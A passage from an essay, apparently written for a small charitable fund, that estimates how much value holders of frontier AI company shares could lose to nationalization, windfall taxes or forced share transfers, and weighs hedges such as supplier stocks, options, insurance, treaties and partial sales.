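| Merges it into a state project or bans its frontier training | 1% | 0.2 | 20% | 0.2 |
| **Average** | | **0.95** | | **0.5** |

The total chance that the state takes half of the company, seizes it, absorbs it or shuts it out of frontier AI is about 17 percent. That is between the Metaculus and Manifold figures for hard nationalization of OpenAI, though the fund may hold its shares well past 2030.

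The 0.29 for compensation assumes that officials act before the public knows that AI will be decisive, so the market price still averages over both futures. In the calculation below, the company has a 70 percent chance of an ordinary future, in which it is worth 1 unit, and a 30 percent chance of a decisive one, in which it is worth 10, so the average is 3.7. An owner who gets 78 percent of 3.7 for a company that will soon be worth 10 receives about 29 percent of its value.

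On those assumptions the fund would plainly expect to keep a lot. It has a 70 percent chance of keeping 95 percent and a 30 percent chance of keeping half, and the average is 81.5 percent. But that average treats both futures as equally valuable. The right calculation weights each by what the shares are worth in it:

- With no state action, expected value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7.
- With state action, it is 0.7 × 1 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 10 × 0.5 = 2.165.
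- The share retained is 2.165 ÷ 3.7 = 58.5 percent.

The state is most likely to act in the future where the shares are worth most, so a plain average that ignores the difference in share value understates the expected loss by 23 percentage points. If the fund's shares would be worth $10 million today with no risk of state action, they would be worth about $2.7 million in the ordinary future and $27 million in the decisive one, before any loss to the state. The expected loss is $4.15 million, or about two fifths of the shares' value today, even though the fund will most likely lose almost nothing. All but about $95,000 of that expected loss comes from the decisive future.

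The general rule is:

share of expected value retained = plain average + covariance of value and retained fraction ÷ expected value

The covariance measures whether two quantities move together. It is negative here because the state takes a larger fraction when the company is worth more. If the state took the same fraction in every future, the covariance would be zero and the plain average would be correct.

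### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Plain average | Share of expected value retained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| Chance of decisive AI is 10%, not 30% | 90.5% | 71.3% |
| Chance of decisive AI is 50% | 72.5% | 54.1% |
| Company is worth 3 in the decisive future, not 10 | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| Company is worth 30 in the decisive future | 81.5% | 53.2% |
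| Owners keep 85% in the ordinary future, not 95% | 74.5% | 56.6% |
| Owners keep 20% in the decisive future, not 50% | 72.5% | 34.2% |
| Owners keep 80% in the decisive future | 90.5% | 82.8% |

The fraction shareholders retain in the decisive future matters most. Changing it by ten percentage points moves the result by about eight points, while the same change in the ordinary future moves it by two. People argue far more about the chance of decisive AI, but that chance matters less, because once the decisive future accounts for most of the value, making it likelier only brings the result closer to 50 percent.

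So a fund with limited time should focus on the right-hand side of the first table. Almost a third of the loss there comes from the last row, the merger or ban. Halving the chance of that row, with officials limiting sales instead, would raise the final result from 58.5 to about 62.5 percent. A fund could learn more about its risk by asking on what terms a company would join a national project than by following every tax proposal.

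The value of 10 may also be too high. AI could be decisive for armies and workers without making its developers rich if several companies had similar models and competed away the profits. If the company were worth the same in both futures, the plain average would be right. If it were worth half as much in the decisive future as in the ordinary one, the fund would keep about 87 percent of expected value, more than under the plain average.

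The government could also nationalize a company whose shares are already worth very little, as Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. (This is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) The idea is less remote than November's valuations suggest. OpenAI's own documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, as Fortune reported in June. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance that the company fails, is worth 0.2, and leaves its owners a fifth of that after a rescue, and that the probability of the ordinary future drops to 55 percent. The plain average falls from 81.5 to about 70 percent, but the share of expected value retained only falls from 58.5 to 56.7 percent, because the company is worth so little when it fails. A rescue therefore matters a lot to someone who needs the money in a slump, but hardly affects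 a fund that holds the shares for their upside.

How much a dollar is worth in each future depends on who holds it. If everyone were richer in the decisive future, making money half as useful to the fund, the figure would rise to about 64 percent. A charity that helps people who lose their jobs to AI might find each dollar twice as useful in that future, and its figure would fall to about 55 percent.

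### Common errors

It is easy to count the same event twice. The soft and hard figures on Metaculus add up to 115 percent, because a company that the state first controls and later owns would appear in both. Share prices can also lead to double counting. If the market expects the state to take two fifths of the value, the fund's $10 million holding already reflects that loss, and multiplying it by 0.585 would deduct it twice. The right adjustment depends on the difference between the fund's estimate and the market's. If the fund believes owners will keep 58.5 percent and the market expects 80 percent, the holding is worth 10 × 0.585 ÷ 0.8, or about $7.3 million. Nobody can observe the market's estimate, so it is worth repeating the calculation with two or three values.

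Another mistake is to treat government control as a total loss for shareholders. Given Manifold's 23 percent chance of government control of Anthropic, the expected loss from control is about 7 percent, rather than 23 percent, if owners keep 70 percent of the value.

People often leave out compensation or assume that it fully covers owners' losses. If owners received nothing for a seizure in the decisive future, the final result would fall from 58.5 to 55 percent. If officials waited until the market price reflected the company's value, and then paid 78 percent of that value, the result would rise to about 64.5 percent. The date of a seizure can therefore affect the result more than whether the courts award any compensation.

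The most costly mistake is to use one probability for every future. An overall 5 percent chance of seizure averages a 1 percent chance in the ordinary future with a 15 percent chance in the decisive one. An investor who uses the 5 percent figure would expect the fund's $10 million to shrink to about $8.15 million, but the same assumptions, properly weighted, leave $5.85 million.

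## What a shareholder can do about the risk

The fund can own other assets alongside its AI shares, buy protection, or sell some shares before the state acts. Nearly all of its expected loss comes from the scenario in which AI proves decisive and the shares are worth far more than they are now, so protection that pays only when the share price falls will not cover most of that loss.

### Holding the suppliers

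Chipmakers, data centre operators and power companies earn money from AI without building models, and a state project that merged the labs would still have to buy chips and electricity. In the previous section's table, a developer's owners keep half of their value on average if AI proves decisive. A chipmaker's owners would face the special tax and the transfer of half the shares, but might keep about 95 percent under the other measures, which would bring their average to about 81 percent.

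The fund gives up some growth in exchange. Suppose a developer is worth ten times as much in the decisive future as in the ordinary one, a chipmaker is worth four times as much, and neither share price reflects the risk of state action. If the state then acts in the decisive future, a dollar invested today becomes $1.35 in the developer and $1.70 in the chipmaker. The developer returns more only if the chipmaker's multiple is below about 2.4.

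The 81 percent is optimistic, because the suppliers depend on the labs. Anthropic alone has committed to buy or lease about $895 billion of goods and services, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A lasting ban on its foreign customers would soon hurt the companies it buys and leases from. A windfall tax would affect Nvidia before any lab. The shares also tend to fall together. *Most donors get risk wrong*, an essay for philanthropists, puts July's fall in chip and AI hardware stocks at more than $1 trillion, and Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) links this autumn's sharp swings partly to fear of a Democratic crackdown on AI.

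WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, an early investor in Anthropic, said in November that his firm had cut its holdings in AI infrastructure. Power companies are probably the safest of the suppliers, since Sanders's bill does not list selling electricity as an AI activity. But regulators limit what many of them can earn, so they would gain the least from an AI boom.

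Owning several developers helps when officials single one out, as they did with Anthropic in February, but does little against a tax or law that covers the industry. Small developers offer only temporary protection, because under Sanders's plan any new AI company would owe the tax once its AI sales reached the bill's threshold, according to the Associated Press's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). A government could also control companies other than Anthropic by taking a few special shares. Porcaro notes that Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta's stock but has 61 percent of the votes. A fund worried about this kind of takeover would prefer companies where shareholders' votes are in proportion to their share of the profits, such as Microsoft or Nvidia.

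### Holding companies under other governments

Foreign shares spread the risk over several governments, but many of those governments are also moving toward state funding or control. Kalash gives India, Britain, the European Union, the Gulf and China as examples. According to the historian Nicholas Mulder, cited by Reuters, governments worldwide have taken half a trillion dollars of assets since 2020, the first such surge since the 1970s.

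Splitting a fund between countries would not reduce its average loss, even if their governments acted independently. Suppose each of two governments has a 30 percent chance of taking half the value of the companies in its country. A fund invested in one country has a 30 percent chance of losing half its money. A fund split evenly between the two has a 9 percent chance of losing half and a 42 percent chance of losing a quarter. The expected loss is 15 percent either way. Splitting the money mainly helps a charity that could not survive a single very bad outcome, for example because it has promised grants for years ahead.

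### Options

A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date. Options on Anthropic began trading on November 23, and their prices implied moves of about 6 percent a day, according to CNA's *Anthropic options post solid debut, trailing SpaceX record*. If moves of that size lasted a year, a one-year put with a fixed price equal to today's share price would be worth about a third of that price under the standard pricing formula. A put that pays only if the shares lose more than half their value would cost about 8 percent of the share price, or $800,000 a year for a fund with $10 million of equally volatile shares.

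Most of the money spent on a put would buy protection against events other than the state taking part of the shares' value. In the decisive future, the fund's shares would be worth $27 million if the state left them alone. If it took half, they would be worth $13.5 million, which is more than they are worth today, so the put would expire worthless. A put does protect against a sudden order such as the June export restriction, and against ordinary bad news, so it suits a holder who must sell within a year. Holders who agree not to sell for some months after a listing usually also agree not to hedge.

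### Insurance and treaties

Political-risk insurance covers investors against expropriation by a government, and often against war and limits on taking money out of a country. The World Bank's insurer, the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, covers cross-border investments in developing countries. The US International Development Finance Corporation mainly covers projects in poorer countries. Neither would insure an American's shares in an American company against action by the US government.

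A private insurer could in principle cover shareholders against nationalization or a windfall tax. But every policyholder would claim on the same day, and the government that caused the loss would probably have authority over the insurer. Policies also usually exclude general taxes and regulation, so the insurer and the shareholders would argue over whether a levy on all AI companies fell under that exclusion.

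Investment treaties have a similar gap. They let an investor from one country take another country's government to international arbitration, usually over expropriation or unfair treatment, but they give an American no such claim against the United States. Loewen, a Canadian funeral company, brought a case under the North American trade agreement after a Mississippi jury awarded $500 million against it. It reorganised in bankruptcy as an American company during the case, and in 2003 the arbitrators dismissed its claims, largely because it was no longer foreign. An American fund could try holding its shares through a foreign subsidiary, but many treaties let a government refuse protection to a shell company that its own citizens control.

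An investment treaty helps foreign shareholders mainly by giving them a second place to dispute compensation. Many aren't covered, because the United States has no such treaty with Britain, Germany or Japan. An American who buys shares in an AI company in a country that does have a treaty with the United States may be better protected against that country's government than against the US government.

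In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) suggests that the companies protect their owners by putting intellectual property in overseas holding companies and data centres in several countries, so that no single government could seize everything. Foreign countries might also hold keys that, used together, could shut the data centres down. He also suggests that governments promise, in laws and treaties, not to nationalize the companies or tax them punitively.

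Much of this would be hard to do now. A company may need a Commerce Department licence to send its best model abroad, and a foreign off-switch in an American data centre would give officials a new reason to take it over. Congress can also pass a law that overrides an earlier treaty in American courts. Bostrom's more practical idea is wide ownership. If politicians, pension funds and foreign states all own shares, more powerful people have a reason to oppose confiscation. He compares this with defence contractors, which protect themselves partly by spreading factories across key political districts. AI companies employ too few people to do the same, and voters may blame them for lost jobs.

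### What a charity's tax exemption covers

Tax exemption protects a charity from taxes on its own income. If Congress doubled the capital gains rate from 20 to 40 percent, a taxable investor selling $10 million of shares that had cost almost nothing would owe another $2 million, and a charity would owe nothing more.

The exemption does not protect the fund from losses inside the company. A permanent 35 percent tax on the company's profit would cut the value of the fund's holding to $6.5 million whether or not the fund was a charity, and a free 5 percent stake would cost it $500,000, the same as any other holder with an equal investment. The exemption would not help with Sanders's levy either, because the company would owe the tax, not the charity.

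Congress can change the exemption too. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that would have raised the tax on the largest foundations' investment income to 10 percent, but the Senate dropped the provision. The rate for a foundation with $10 million in assets would have stayed at 1.39 percent.

Taxable holders can use a charity's tax exemption by giving it shares instead of selling them first. They usually avoid capital gains tax and can deduct the gift, within limits. But the money can go only to charitable purposes, and American charities may not support candidates and may lobby only within limits. A holder who mainly wants to influence AI policy may do better to sell and pay the tax.

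### Whether pledged shares are safer

The Straits Times reports that about a fifth of Anthropic's shares will go to public purposes, counting the Public Benefit Fund, the founders' pledges and the matching of employees' gifts. Kalash thinks giving the public a share of the gains could protect AI companies politically, and a politician might find it awkward to take money already going to hospitals or laid-off workers.

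There is little sign so far that pledging shares to charity lowers the risk. Sanders's bill cites Anthropic's support for a sovereign wealth fund as an argument for the transfer, and a levy on the whole company takes as much from pledged shares as from any others. Donors also still decide where the pledged money goes. Sanders told the Associated Press that he wants to end the "unilateral and total power" of a few billionaires over AI, and giving the money to a billionaire's foundation does not obviously address that complaint.

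Officials may also dislike the causes that pledged shares would support. Many people who made money from Anthropic want to spend it on AI safety, which often means pressing for rules that the Trump administration opposes. To the administration, a large charitable pledge can look like a campaign fund for its critics. Anthropic has partly met this objection by promising that none of the Public Benefit Fund's equity will pay for lobbying or political giving, but its founders and staff have made no such promise about their own money. A Democratic administration might be friendlier to AI safety and still distrust technology billionaires. Pledged shares should therefore be assigned the same probabilities of nationalization and windfall taxation as other shares.

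### Selling or spending part of the stake

Selling is the only option here that protects the fund against every measure, whatever happens, because a government can't take shares the fund no longer owns. But the fund also gives up any future gains on those shares.

In the earlier case, the market price of $10 million is based on owners keeping 80 percent of the value, but the fund expects them to keep 58.5 percent, so it values the shares at $7.3 million. That is a weighted average of $3.2 million if AI stays ordinary and $16.9 million if it proves decisive. If the fund sells 30 percent of its shares at the market price, it gets $3 million in cash, and its total is $5.2 million if AI stays ordinary or $14.8 million if it proves decisive. The sale raises the weighted average from $7.3 million to $8.1 million.

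That comparison treats a dollar as equally useful whenever the fund spends it. But a charity that supports people who lose their jobs to AI might do twice as much good with a dollar after the economy changes, while one trying to influence the first AI laws might do half as much. The next table counts everything in millions of dollars' worth of good at today's prices.

| What a dollar achieves after decisive AI, compared with today | Half as much | The same | Twice as much |
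| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep everything | 4.8 | 7.3 | 12.4 |
| Sell 30 percent and spend it now | 6.3 | 8.1 | 11.7 |
| Sell 30 percent and save the cash | 5.9 | 8.1 | 12.6 |

Selling shares to spend the money now is better than holding them unless a dollar achieves more than about 1.5 times as much after decisive AI as it does now. Selling and saving the cash is better than holding up to about 2.3 times, because the saved cash also becomes more useful in that future. These break-even points would rise to 2.0 and 4.9 if share prices ignored state action, and both would be 1 if investors already agreed with the fund about the risk of state action.

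A partial sale makes sense because nobody knows how useful money will be later, and because the last million dollars of a budget usually does less good than the first. Without these two considerations, the fund should sell everything or nothing, because the same break-even applies to every share.

A disagreement with the market about AI can outweigh all of this. Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson of Forethought think that investors are underrating transformative AI and that a philanthropist could plausibly expect returns of 10 to 100 times the money invested. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* they make a case for spending most philanthropic money once AI is speeding up its own development, when it could do much of the work that charities now struggle to hire people for. Suppose investors put the chance of decisive AI at 10 percent and ignore the risk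 of nationalization and windfall taxes, while the fund puts the chance at 30 percent. Even after subtracting the expected losses to the state, the shares are worth about 14 percent more to the fund than their price, so it should hold them if it counts only dollars.

But they think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, and a fund with $10 million is a small donor. Much of the other money that might go to the same causes is also in AI shares. A fifth of Anthropic was worth around $300 billion at the listing price, counting shares it has promised but not yet issued. If the shares rise tenfold, charities that work on AI will probably have more money than they can easily spend, and the fund's own gain will matter less. So a small fund has good reason to assume that a dollar will achieve less later, and to sell and spend part of its stake early.

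Ordinary price risk supports the same conclusion. Ya Libnan cites a study by the investment firm Truist of 32 of the largest stock market listings, in which more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50 percent at some point in their first year.

Some shareholders can't sell right away. Most of Anthropic's earlier holders agreed to wait up to 180 days after the listing, and the founders and holders of more than 0.5 percent up to 365 days, according to The Tech Portal, although about 3.6 billion shares can be sold sooner. A charity that received its shares as a gift should check whether the donor's restriction still applies to them. A taxable seller owes up to 23.8 percent of the gain in federal tax, but would also owe it on a later sale, so selling now mostly means paying the tax earlier.

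### Signs that should prompt a new estimate

The fund should decide in advance what would make it revise its estimate, and by how much. The figures below adjust the previous section's chances for the decisive future, where the starting result is 58.5 percent.

| Sign | Change in the estimate | Share of expected value retained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A committee reports out a bill to transfer half the shares | Chance of the transfer doubles to 30 percent | 55% |
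| A Defense Production Act (DPA) order reserves much of a lab's computing capacity | Chance of a merger or ban rises from 20 to 30 percent | 54% |
| A lab gives the state a free 5 percent stake | Owners keep 5 percent less in every case | 56% |
| A major AI incident kills people or shuts down essential services | Chance of a merger or ban doubles to 40 percent | 50% |

In the first two rows and the last, the extra probability comes from the milder outcome in which officials only limit who may buy the best models. All the changes are guesses.

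The details of each event matter more than the headline. Any senator can introduce a bill, but most bills never win the committee majority they need to advance. Even a bill that reaches the floor is a small risk if the president would veto it. A Defense Production Act order that requires a company to serve the Pentagon first, at the usual price, should make no difference to shareholders.

When a government takes a stake in a company, shareholders can check whether the agreement gives the government a way to exit. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) describes Washington's recent stakes as bids for control without an exit strategy, unlike past bailouts. Reuters reports that Trump said he "should have asked for more" from Intel, so a second request to the same company would be a worse sign than the first.

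By the time the fund reads the news, other investors will have read it too, and the price will have moved. A fall in the fund's estimate from 58.5 to 50 percent is a reason to sell only if the price has fallen by less than that change justifies. The fund is most likely to gain an advantage from documents that few people read closely, such as the text of an order or the warrant terms in a stake agreement.

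Some measures also come without warning, as the June export restriction did. Shareholders bound by the 180-day limit cannot sell until mid-May 2027, more than four months after the new Congress first meets, so they can use warning signs only to plan what to do when the limit ends.
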